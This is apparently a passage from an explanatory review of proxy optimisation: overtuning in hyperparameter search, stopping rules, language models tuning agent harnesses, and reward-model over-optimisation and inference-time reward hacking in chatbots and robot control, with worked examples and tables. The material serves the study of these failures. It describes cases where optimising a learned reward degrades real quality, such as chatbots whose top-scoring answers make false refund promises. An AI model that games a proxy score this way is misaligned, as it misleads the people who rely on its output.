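They prove that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could get a higher score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the score includes, so the search would not have finished.

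Suppose a feed shows each user 100 posts a day, some chosen because people click on them and some written by friends. Each kind is worth the square root of the number shown, so the first few posts of each kind add the most value. The score counts only the clickable posts.

| Clickable posts | Friends' posts | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
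| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The search improves the feed until it has 50 posts of each kind, then makes it worse, and ends by removing friends' posts altogether.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an omitted attribute can reach its minimum without harm, because the minimum may be acceptable. They also show that the loss can grow without limit if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and if pushing the world far in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. The second condition often holds because of diminishing returns. In their example, a recommender system has four goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value eventually fell below its starting point whichever two goals they put in the score.

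### Adding measures and correcting the score

A guardrail works by raising the minimum. If the feed's operator requires at least 40 posts from friends, the search ends with 60 clickable posts and 40 from friends, which is worth 14.1, almost the best possible. The minimum does not need to be precise, because any minimum from 20 to 80 leaves users at least as well off as they were at the start.

The operator could also forbid the search to change anything outside the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under this rule, every gain in the score is a real gain if the score values the listed attributes correctly. But it would be very hard for a machine to avoid affecting the many things nobody has listed. In the feed, the rule would also prevent any improvement, because every extra clickable post displaces one from a friend.

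Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put more emphasis on changing the score during the search. At regular intervals, the operator looks at the results and keeps the score, replaces it or stops the search. This is not always safe, because a machine could destroy a great deal of something the score omits just to raise the score slightly. The only safe choice with such a machine is to switch it off at once.

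They therefore assume that the machine wastes nothing, and takes resources from unlisted attributes only to improve listed ones. The operator can then score whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses, and any small enough gain in the score will be a real gain. At the start, an extra clickable post adds about 0.11 to the feed's value and losing a friend's post subtracts about 0.06, so it makes sense to count clicks. With 50 posts of each kind, the two amounts are equal, and the operator should stop or change the score. The operator has to check often, because a tuner that went from 20 clickable posts to 100 between checks would pass the best point unnoticed.

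The operator can in theory reach the best possible state by combining regular correction with a ban on side effects. But the assumptions behind both methods must hold, and the operator still has to know what people value and how much.

Suppose the feed also carries local news, whose value, like that of the other kinds of post, is the square root of the number of posts. The feed starts with 20 clickable posts, 40 from friends and 40 news items, for a total value of 17.1. The operator, who has thought about friends but not about news, sets a floor of 40 friends' posts. The search then replaces all the news with clickable posts, and the value falls to 14.1, compared with 10 if there had been no floor. The operator sees clickable posts triple while friends' posts hold steady, and may learn of the loss only when someone asks about the missing news.

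## Does longer hyperparameter search make models worse on new data?

Longer hyperparameter searches produce models that do slightly better on new data on average, but some end with a worse model than they had found earlier. This can happen even when the score covers everything that matters, because a tuner that compares hundreds of configurations on the same validation cases may choose one that happens to suit those cases. Some people therefore think operators should stop early even when they trust the score, but more reliable scores seem to help more than shorter searches.

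### Measuring overtuning

*Overtuning* means ending a search with an incumbent that does worse on new data than an earlier incumbent did. Suppose a search has five incumbents in turn:

| Trial | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| 30 | 83.2% | 80.6% |
| 90 | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| 300 | 84.4% | 81.7% |

The search reached 82.0% on the test data but ended at 81.7%, so the overtuning is 0.3 points. To compare different searches, Schneider and colleagues divide this loss by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration, which is 3 points here. The result, *relative overtuning*, is 0.1, so the search lost a tenth of what it had gained. At 1, the search has lost all of its gain, and above 1, the final model is worse than the first.

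The final incumbent's validation accuracy is also 2.7 points higher than its test accuracy. Overtuning occurs only when a worse configuration gets a higher validation score than a better one, so this gap is not overtuning.

### Seven collections of past searches

Schneider and colleagues looked for overtuning in seven published collections of tuning results: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and "reshuffling". Each collection records validation and test performance for many configurations, datasets and learning algorithms. The searches they analysed either drew configurations at random or used a fixed grid, from which they could simulate a random search.

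About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and in 70% the relative overtuning was below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, so the operator would have done better to keep the first configuration. The FCNet collection had almost no overtuning, but in TabRepo and the reshuffling collection more than half the searches had some, and more than 15% ended with a worse configuration than the one they started with.

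These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no incumbent beat the first configuration's test performance by at least 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The formula divides by that improvement, so a very small one would give a meaningless ratio. If none of the omitted searches did any harm, about 6% of all searches ended worse than they began, compared with 10% of those included. But some of the omitted searches may have done harm, because when the first configuration is the best one on test data, any change of incumbent lowers test performance, and the formula cannot count that loss.

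Relative overtuning can also be high when the loss is trivial. If a search raises test accuracy from 80.0% to 80.2% but ends at 79.9%, its relative overtuning is 1.5, although the final model is only 0.1 percentage points worse than the first. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can overstate the problem when there is little to gain from tuning.

### More data or fewer trials

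The reshuffling collection shows which conditions make overtuning likely. It includes 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, covering every combination of four learning algorithms, three metrics, three amounts of data and four ways of calculating the validation score. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these searches to separate the effects of these factors.

Longer searches were more likely to overtune, but the effect levelled off. The table shows estimates from the published coefficients for CatBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, when tuned for accuracy. The first row is a search of 500 trials with 500 cases, a fifth of which serve as a single validation set. Each later row differs from the first only in the settings listed.

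| Search | Estimated chance of some overtuning |
|---|---|
| 500 trials, 500 cases, single validation set | 72% |
| 100 trials | 64% |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 62% |
| 5,000 cases | 58% |
| 5,000 cases and repeated cross-validation | 46% |

Repeated cross-validation and using ten times as much data each reduce the risk of overtuning more than cutting the search to a fifth of its length does. But repeated cross-validation trains 25 models per trial instead of one, so an operator with a fixed computing budget could run far fewer trials. In searches that overtuned, repeated cross-validation reduced the relative loss by about 40%, and using 5,000 cases reduced it by about a third.

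Schneider and colleagues compared accuracy with two other metrics: log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, and ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Searches using either alternative overtuned more often than searches using accuracy, but lost less when they did. With log loss, the relative loss was less than half as large as with accuracy.

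The choice of learning algorithm mattered more than any of these factors. Where overtuning occurred, the relative loss for CatBoost was about 15 times that for elastic net, a simple linear method. A more flexible algorithm gives a search more ways to fit the quirks of the validation data.

The two Bayesian tuners in the collection overtuned slightly more often than random search, but their relative losses were about a quarter smaller. One might expect more severe overtuning from Bayesian optimisation, because it deliberately returns to regions with high validation scores. One of the two tuners also found configurations that did measurably better on test data.

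Schneider and colleagues also examined reshuffling, or dividing the data into new training and validation sets for every trial, so that no configuration can be selected just because it suits one particular split. Overall, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common, but with a single validation set and ROC AUC as the metric, it reduced the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to better final models.

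Another precaution is to hold back extra data for choosing among the best candidates at the end. Schneider and colleagues review a 2018 study in which Lévesque found that this made the final models worse, because it left less data for the search. They also describe a method, proposed by Ng in 1997, that estimates how many configurations a search can compare before the winner starts to get worse, and uses that estimate to choose a configuration somewhat below the top of the ranking. The method worked well on noisy data but was too cautious when there was little noise.

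### The problem of hindsight

Even when a search overtunes, stopping sooner may have given a worse result. Overtuning is measured by comparing the final incumbent with the best earlier one, which the operator can identify only from the test data. In the five-incumbent example, the full search overtuned but still reached 81.7%, while stopping at trial 8 would have given 81.0% and stopping at trial 30 would have given 80.6%. Stopping early would have helped only between trial 90 and trial 299.

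The test scores also contain some chance error. If several incumbents are equally good, one will still have the highest test score by chance, and the calculation will count the others as worse. This error probably accounts for some of the overtuning measured in the seven collections.

To test whether stopping early helps, researchers have to choose a stopping rule that uses only what the operator can see, apply it to many searches, and compare the resulting models with those from full searches.

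### A stopping rule based on noise

*Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Makarova, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule that ends a search when the remaining gains are too small for the validation data to measure reliably.

Their argument starts from a limit on how far the incumbent can be from the best configuration. Suppose that no validation score is more than 1 point away from the true accuracy, and that the best configuration has a true accuracy of 82%. Its validation score must be at least 81%, so the highest validation score that any configuration could get is also at least 81%. If the incumbent is 0.5 points below that highest score, its validation score is at least 80.5% and its true accuracy is at least 79.5%. It therefore falls short of the best configuration by at most 2.5 points. In general,

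true shortfall ≤ 2 × statistical error + simple regret

where the simple regret is the gap in validation scores. Searching until the simple regret is zero would lower the limit from 2.5 points to 2. No amount of searching on the same data can remove the other 2 points. Makarova and colleagues therefore suggest stopping when the simple regret is about as small as the statistical error.

The operator knows neither quantity, so the rule estimates both. It estimates the simple regret using the statistical model from Bayesian optimisation. If the highest plausible score for any configuration is 84.3% under that model, and the lowest plausible score for the best one tried so far is 83.5%, the rule estimates that the simple regret is at most 0.8 points.

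For the statistical error, the rule uses the spread of scores in cross-validation. If the scores from k folds have a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of their average is approximately

s × √(1/k + size of one fold / size of the training set)

With ten folds, each fold is one ninth the size of the data used for training, so the square root is √(1/10 + 1/9), or 0.46. If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the threshold is about 0.9 points. The bound of 0.8 points is below this, so the search stops. The second term, 1/9, accounts for the overlap between the ten training sets, which makes the average less certain than it would be if the scores were independent. Without that term, the threshold would be only 0.6 points.

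Both estimates can be wrong. The bound on the simple regret holds only if the statistical model is reliable, and Schneider and colleagues point out that there is no unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation score. The threshold may also be too high for comparing configurations. When the tuner scores them all on the same ten folds, an unusually hard fold lowers all their scores, so the difference between two scores can be more reliable than either score alone.

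### How the stopping rules compare

Makarova and colleagues tuned random forest and XGBoost on 19 small datasets with ten-fold cross-validation. They ran each search for 200 trials, then calculated what would have happened if various stopping rules had ended it sooner. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for random forest and the second is for XGBoost. The increase in test error is relative, so a 5% increase would raise an error rate of 20% to 21%.

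| Stopping rule | Time saved | Increase in test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 200 trials | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| No improvement in 10 trials | 84%, 84% | 3.1%, 5.1% |
| No improvement in 30 trials | 69%, 67% | 2.2%, 2.6% |
| No improvement in 50 trials | 50%, 50% | 1.5%, 2.1% |
| Expected improvement below a very small threshold | 89%, 72% | 5.2%, 4.5% |
| Probability of improvement below a very small threshold | 89%, 74% | 5.5%, 4.4% |
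| Noise-based rule | 32%, 14% | 0.4%, 0.3% |
| Noise-based rule with a threshold about 50% higher | 58%, 22% | 1.3%, 0.6% |

Every rule that stopped early increased the average test error. Makarova and colleagues found that some searches had a better model at the stopping point than at the end, but this did not make up for the improvements lost by stopping other searches early. On these datasets, the reason to stop early is to save time.

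The noise-based rule increased the error the least, largely because it let most searches run longer. It is fairer to compare rules that save similar amounts of time, and on that basis the noise-based rule had a small advantage for random forest. With the higher threshold, it saved 58% of the time and increased the error by 1.3%, while stopping after 50 trials without improvement saved 50% of the time and increased the error by 1.5%.

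Stopping after a fixed number of trials without improvement is an easy rule to understand, but the right number varies between problems. In a second experiment, which tuned neural networks for up to 500 trials, stopping after 10 trials without improvement gave very poor results on one dataset, where a full search would have reduced the error by about 60% on average. Xie and colleagues found that a similar rule sometimes beat their cost-aware one, but they subtracted the cost of every trial from the result, which favours rules that stop quickly.

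Expected improvement is hard to use as a stopping rule because the operator has to choose a threshold that has little intuitive meaning. The thresholds from earlier work ended many of these searches much too soon, and even the far smaller ones in the table lost about 5% in test error. A threshold based on the cost of a trial would be easier to justify, though it would not account for noise in the scores.

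Makarova and colleagues tested a rule that stops the search once the best configuration found so far probably scores within a set tolerance of the best attainable score. This is the closest they came to testing the satisficer's rule of stopping at a target score. With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule ended all 200 neural-network searches early, and 41 of them were further from the best score than the tolerance allowed. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it ended 112 early, and 12 of those were outside the tolerance.

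A target is easier to apply than a tolerance because it needs no estimate of the best attainable score. For the same reason, it does not show the operator when much better configurations are within reach. It also needs a margin for noise. With the standard deviation of 0.9 points from the ten-fold example, an operator who needs a true accuracy of 80% should require a measured score of about 81.5%, or higher if the search tries many configurations.

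Schneider and colleagues later added the noise-based rule to one of their Bayesian tuners, using five-fold cross-validation. In searches that overtuned, the relative loss was about 24% smaller with the rule. They consider this a small effect and suggest that the tuner and cross-validation had already prevented most overtuning, or that the rule sometimes stopped the search before it found a better configuration. Even a large reduction would not prove that the models were better, because a search that stops after one trial has no overtuning, however poor its model.

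### Agents that tune harnesses

Companies have begun to use language models to tune the harnesses of other AI agents. The tuner reads the results of past attempts, rewrites the prompts or code around the agent, and tests the new version. Noise is a bigger problem here than in most hyperparameter searches. An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Each attempt is also expensive, so the tuner usually compares candidates on only a few dozen cases.

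*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five recent Claude, GPT and Kimi models tune a harness. The researchers ran each model in two coding programs, making ten tuners. Each tuner could see detailed results on one set of cases but only average scores on a validation set, and could run through each set at most four times. It then submitted one harness, which the researchers scored on hidden test cases. They report the gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a harness that raises the score from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5.

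| Task | Starting score | Lowest and highest gain | Margin for noise | Combinations that gained more than the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents (OfficeQA) | 34% | 0.07 and 0.63 | 0.045 | 10 of 10 |
| Research in a fixed collection (BrowseComp-Plus) | 46% | −0.03 and 0.48 | 0.066 | 7 of 10 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 24% | 0.01 and 0.29 | 0.054 | 8 of 10 |

On a fourth task, GAIA, the starting harness did not work at all, so any working agent counted as a gain. On the other three, 25 of the 30 average gains were larger than the noise, and no combination made the agent worse by more than the margin. Most of the improvement was therefore real, although the starting harnesses were deliberately simple, which left plenty of room to improve.

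The submitted harness's test score was usually lower than the best validation score during the search. Ursekar and colleagues cannot tell whether the tuners had picked lucky candidates or the validation cases were easier. Either would count as overtuning only if an earlier candidate had done better on the test cases. The searches were also short, with only four passes through the validation cases, so they provide little evidence about what would happen after hundreds of trials.

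A tuning method can produce a good average gain even if many of its runs fail to improve the agent. Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb ran each tuning method repeatedly with different sets of cases. On a benchmark of function calls, where the tuner had 100 cases for choosing among candidates, every run of every method improved the agent on new cases. On simulated retail customer service, the tuner had only 20 such cases. A hill-climbing method called BetterHarness produced the best single harness on that task, 23 percentage points better than the original, but only 58% of its runs improved the agent.

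A success rate measured on 20 cases usually has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a tuner can easily mistake a bad harness for a good one. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the number of cases may not be the whole explanation.

Zhao and colleagues got more reliable results by limiting what the tuner could change. Their method, PRISM, lets it edit the code around the agent's tools in only three ways, such as correcting malformed requests. On the retail task, every run improved the agent, by 14.9 points on average. When the researchers removed the limit, the average gain fell to 4.7 points and a quarter of the runs brought no improvement. Running the agent also cost less with PRISM, at $13 per search against $112 for BetterHarness. The limit did not shorten the search, and the researchers leave to future work the use of reliability as a signal for when to stop.

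Testing each candidate on fewer cases may do little harm if the cases keep changing. In *Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026), the tuner selected a new fifth of the validation cases each round, favouring those on which earlier harnesses had disagreed. On held-out text classification, the resulting harnesses averaged 49.3% accuracy, compared with 48.6% when the tuner used all the cases every round and 47.2% when it reused the same fifth. The best of the simple starting harnesses scored 41.6%.

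Miyai and colleagues suggest that the search using all the cases may have overfitted to them. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only 0.7 points and each average comes from three runs that varied by about as much. Their Terminal-Bench results cannot settle the question either, because they used the same 89 tasks to tune the harnesses and to report the final scores.

In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tuned harnesses for three small models on seven business tasks. They limited each search to $20 because gains had levelled off by that point in pilot searches. Performance on held-out cases improved significantly for 16 of the 21 model-task pairs. They advise splitting a budget across several independent searches instead of spending it on one long one, because separate searches explore more varied ideas.

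The gains depended on how much the cases had in common. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of different workflows in two of the tasks, the tuned agents' accuracy fell from 89.1% with the fewest workflows to 68.0% with the most. An operator whose customers start asking for new kinds of help could therefore lose much of the gain from tuning, even if the search had chosen the best harness for the original cases.

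A harness can also do well on new cases only when they are run under the same conditions as the search. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tuned a harness for the open model GPT-OSS-20B to predict criminal charges from descriptions of legal cases. On 100 test cases, the tuned harness raised the single-attempt success rate by 25 percentage points. With 64 attempts per case, the model found the right answer at least once in 53 cases with the original harness and 56 with the tuned one. Tuning mostly made the model more consistent on cases it could already solve.

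Kim and colleagues then used the same harness on three unfamiliar classification tasks. With a single attempt, it did slightly better than the original harness on two of them, but with 64 attempts it solved fewer cases on all three. An operator who samples many answers and keeps the best one could therefore get worse results by switching to a harness that does better on single attempts.

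## How far can a learned reward be optimised before quality falls?

Optimising a reward model's score usually improves a chatbot's answers at first and then makes them worse. Larger validation sets reduce overtuning but do not prevent this decline, because some of the reward model's errors are systematic. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour long answers will favour them on any set of questions. Researchers have fitted curves to the rise and fall in quality, but the peak moves when the reward model changes, and an operator cannot find it without some information about real quality.

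### A large reward model in place of people

Finding the peak requires true scores for a very large number of answers, and paying people to provide them would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

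They measured how hard they had optimised by *KL divergence*, which is how far a model has moved from its starting point. Each answer the tuned model gives has one probability under the tuned model and another under the starting model. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the tuned model's answers. It is 0 for a model that has not changed. If a model now gives only the better half of its former answers, each twice as often as before, its KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

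For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the model's answers, best-of-N makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. With N = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely and the median answer about 1/2,000 as likely. The formula is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers.

### Two curves

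Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve for each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the starting model is

best-of-N: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

The researchers estimated a and b from the data separately for each method. A larger a means quality rises faster at first, and a larger b means the reward model's errors reduce quality more as optimisation continues.

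Suppose that a = 2 and b = 0.5 for best-of-N, with gains measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

| N | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.79 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.32 |

The gain peaks at d = a/2b, which is 2 here, or N of about 147. The curve is fairly flat near the peak. An operator who stops at N = 16 gets 90% of the maximum gain with about a ninth of the computation needed to reach the peak, and one who continues to N = 1,000 still gets 95%.

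In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so its position is much more sensitive to the estimates of a and b. Raising a/b from 3 to 3.7 doubles the distance to the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to N = 60,000. They found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further in KL divergence than best-of-N does for the same improvement or decline. A KL limit that suits best-of-N would therefore stop reinforcement learning too soon.

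The curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can behave very differently. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that the smaller model scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The answer it scored highest out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The answer it scored highest out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

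The gold score also comes from a model, so it can be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models tend to resemble one another, and that human raters sometimes prefer answers that only look right. If the gold model and the smaller reward model share a mistake, quality can fall while the gold score keeps rising. Quality as judged by real people could therefore peak earlier than these experiments suggest.

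### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every size, but *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so the peak also came later.

More training data raised the peak and reduced the fall after it, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training four times on the same set did not.

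Changing the size of the chatbot made less difference. With the same reward model, quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for chatbots of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger one had less to gain. An operator might therefore be able to find the peak with a small chatbot and use it for a larger one, but a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence for this.

A common safeguard is to penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, but this did not raise the peak gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the chatbot had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result.

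An operator can also collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model with them. If a and b stay the same, the reinforcement-learning curve implies that k equal rounds of this would put the peak k times as far out. Gao and colleagues predicted this but left testing it to later work.

Over-optimisation also occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train a chatbot on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true measure of quality. It found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

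### Setting the limit from the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the effect of data. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and show that two things limit the average gain:

- **Distance.** A model with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its reward model is.
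- **Data.** A reward model trained on M comparisons has information about at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of those suit a given question, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), roughly what one would get by picking the best of them.

Once K reaches about log(pM), increasing it further cannot add much and risks over-optimisation. This suggests that an operator could set a limit on K in advance from the size of the training data, without measuring quality again.

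Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The height of the peak closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. By that relation, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

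But the researchers used gold scores to find each peak, trying values of N up to 8,192. Their results therefore support the formula for the peak's height but do not test whether an operator could use log(pM) to locate the peak. The theory constrains that location only loosely. For 300,000 comparisons that all suit the question, the data terms in its lower and upper bounds correspond to N of about 2,100 and 1.6 million. An operator would also have to guess p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure.

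### HedgeTune

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, take the more direct approach of measuring true quality once and calculating the best N from it. Their procedure, HedgeTune, has four steps for best-of-N:

1. Score a sample of answers with the reward model and with a trusted measure, such as a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use.
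2. Convert each reward-model score into a percentile, u, between 0 and 1.
3. For a trial value of N, calculate the average of true score × (1/N + log u) over the answers that best-of-N would select. This is the rate at which average quality changes as N rises.
4. Adjust N until the result is zero, then round it to a whole number.

The term 1/N + log u is positive for answers with high reward-model scores and negative for the rest. At N = 4 it changes sign at the 78th percentile, so raising N shifts probability from answers below that point to those above it. At the N where quality peaks, the effects of this shift on quality cancel out.

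In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, true quality rises up to the 92nd percentile of the reward model's score, then falls to zero at the top. Average quality is 0.19 for a single answer, peaks at 0.68 when the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 12 or 13 answers, and drops to 0.27 when it picks from 100. The HedgeTune algorithm finds the peak in average quality exactly.

The method relies on a theorem that average quality changes direction at most once as N rises. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, but it cannot hold that generally. Suppose an answer is useful only if its reward model score is between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.05%. The chance of selecting a useful answer is then 45% for a single sample, 75% for N = 4, 5% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 10,000. A search for the point where the slope is zero could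 stop at the low point near N = 100. The theorem does hold if true quality rises and then falls only once as the reward model's score increases.

Khalaf and colleagues also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. As N increased in best-of-N sampling, quality rose and then fell with some reward models. With others it fell from the start, so a single answer was best. In a few cases it stayed flat or fell until N was large, then rose. Quality more often peaked and then fell when the reward model had less data or noisier labels. An operator who retrains the reward model therefore cannot assume that the old value of N is still right.

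### Choosing less sharply

*Soft best-of-N* also draws N answers, but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, their chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. Setting λ to 0 gives every answer the same chance, while a very large λ almost always picks the highest-scoring answer, as ordinary best-of-N does. An operator can therefore optimise less strongly against the reward model by lowering λ, without changing N.

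Khalaf and colleagues found that, with a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-N reached the same peak as best-of-N and then stayed almost level as N grew. In an artificial test where the reward model was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N improved average quality by about 10% once N reached around 50.

Choosing λ still requires measuring true quality, because that is the only way an operator can check for the sign of the best setting, which is that a higher reward-model score no longer goes with higher quality among the selected answers. The calculation is also less dependable than for best-of-N, because the theorem does not cover it and simple estimates were numerically unstable.

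### Best-of-N in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-N to a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. At each decision, the model proposes N short movements. A simulator predicts the result of each over the next five control steps and scores it, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot then carries out the highest-scoring movement.

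The researchers built errors into this simulator. In one version, the predicted positions of objects were off by a random amount, typically about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly. An accurate simulator provided the true scores. The robot was also simulated, and attempted each of 60 tasks ten times under each condition.

| | Finished safely | Broke a safety rule |
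|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| N = 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Across all tasks, choosing among 75 movements was still better than taking the first one. But the errors removed nearly half of the gain in safe completion and about four-fifths of the gain in safety.

On some tasks, a larger N made results worse. At the hardest level of the tasks involving people, with the arm simulated as too strong, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. With 18 attempts per task instead of ten, it fell from 77% to 64%. When the robot had to hand over a soda can with noisy positions, it succeeded in five of ten attempts at N = 5 and one of ten at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so they show that a larger N can make results worse, but not how often it does. They also show that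 one N would not suit every task.

Filtering out every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe would not solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues applied such a filter to saved decisions with noisy positions. The number of selected movements that looked safe but broke a rule rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Part of that rise may come from the 268 decisions left out at N = 5 because no candidate looked safe. Still, a filter that uses only the faulty predictions cannot catch an unsafe movement that is predicted to be safe.

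The team then tried soft best-of-N at N = 75. They divided the scores by their typical spread so that the setting β would be roughly comparable across error types. The table shows the share of attempts finished safely, followed by the share that broke a safety rule.

| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 | β used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 2 |
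| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 8 |

The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because these are the settings that did well on the same 60 tasks. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, and chance could account for a difference of four points. An operator who did not know which error the simulator had would not know which β to use.

With the arm too weak, soft selection using the faulty simulator safely finished 53.0% of tasks, compared with 49.8% for best-of-75 using the accurate one. If the difference is not due to chance, the likely reason is that even the accurate simulator's score is a proxy, because it covers only the next five steps and the goal is to finish the whole task.

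Khattar and colleagues also used true scores from a few tasks to find better weights for safety and progress, then tested those weights on 57 other tasks. When the arm was too strong, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the arm was too weak, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and the robot broke safety rules more often. When positions were noisy, they fitted and tested the weights on the same 60 tasks. The fitted weight on safety was zero, and both safe completions and broken rules increased.

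### Can an operator find the peak without measuring the goal?

An operator cannot tell from reward-model scores alone where quality peaks. Suppose two chatbots' answers receive identical scores, but the top-scoring 1% are excellent answers for the first chatbot and false promises of refunds for the second. Any stopping rule based only on the scores will choose the same N (the number of answers sampled per prompt) for both, although the first operator should keep increasing N and the second should stop.

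To find where quality begins to fall, an operator must therefore either measure quality or rely on an assumption instead. Karwowski and colleagues' rule depends on an assumed limit on the angle between the proxy and the goal, and the data formula depends on an assumed value for p. Groups of reward models and the caution penalty that Yu and colleagues tested can reduce the fall without new labels, but they do not show where it begins.

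| Method | True labels needed | Number used | Does the result carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the best-of-N curve | Quality of the selected answers at several values of N | Gold scores for samples up to N = 60,000 | Nearly the same peak for two sizes of chatbot, but it moved with the reward model |
| Data formula (Aouad and colleagues) | None beyond the comparisons used in training | 600 to 300,000 comparisons, plus gold scores to check the peak | Untested as a way to choose N |
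| HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues) | Reward-model and true scores for the same answers | About 10 million answers with gold scores, with no stated minimum | The pattern changed with the reward model's training data |
| Soft best-of-N for robots (Khattar and colleagues) | Results of complete attempts at each β | 600 attempts per setting | The best β changed with the type of error |
| New weights for robots (Khattar and colleagues) | True scores for all 75 candidates at each decision | 90 decisions for each arm error, 1,800 for noisy positions | Helped slightly on new tasks with one error and did harm with another |

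The numbers in the table are large partly because the researchers wanted to draw whole curves using cheap labels from models and simulators. An operator who only wants a good N needs far fewer labels. Suppose best-of-N follows the invented curve above, with its peak at N = 147, and the operator measures the gain at N = 4 and N = 16 to estimate a and b. With 100 labelled answers at each setting, an average is typically off by about 0.1 standard deviations. An error of that size in the gain at N = 16 would put the calculated peak at about N = 2,100 if the measurement is too high, or about N = 42 if it is too low.

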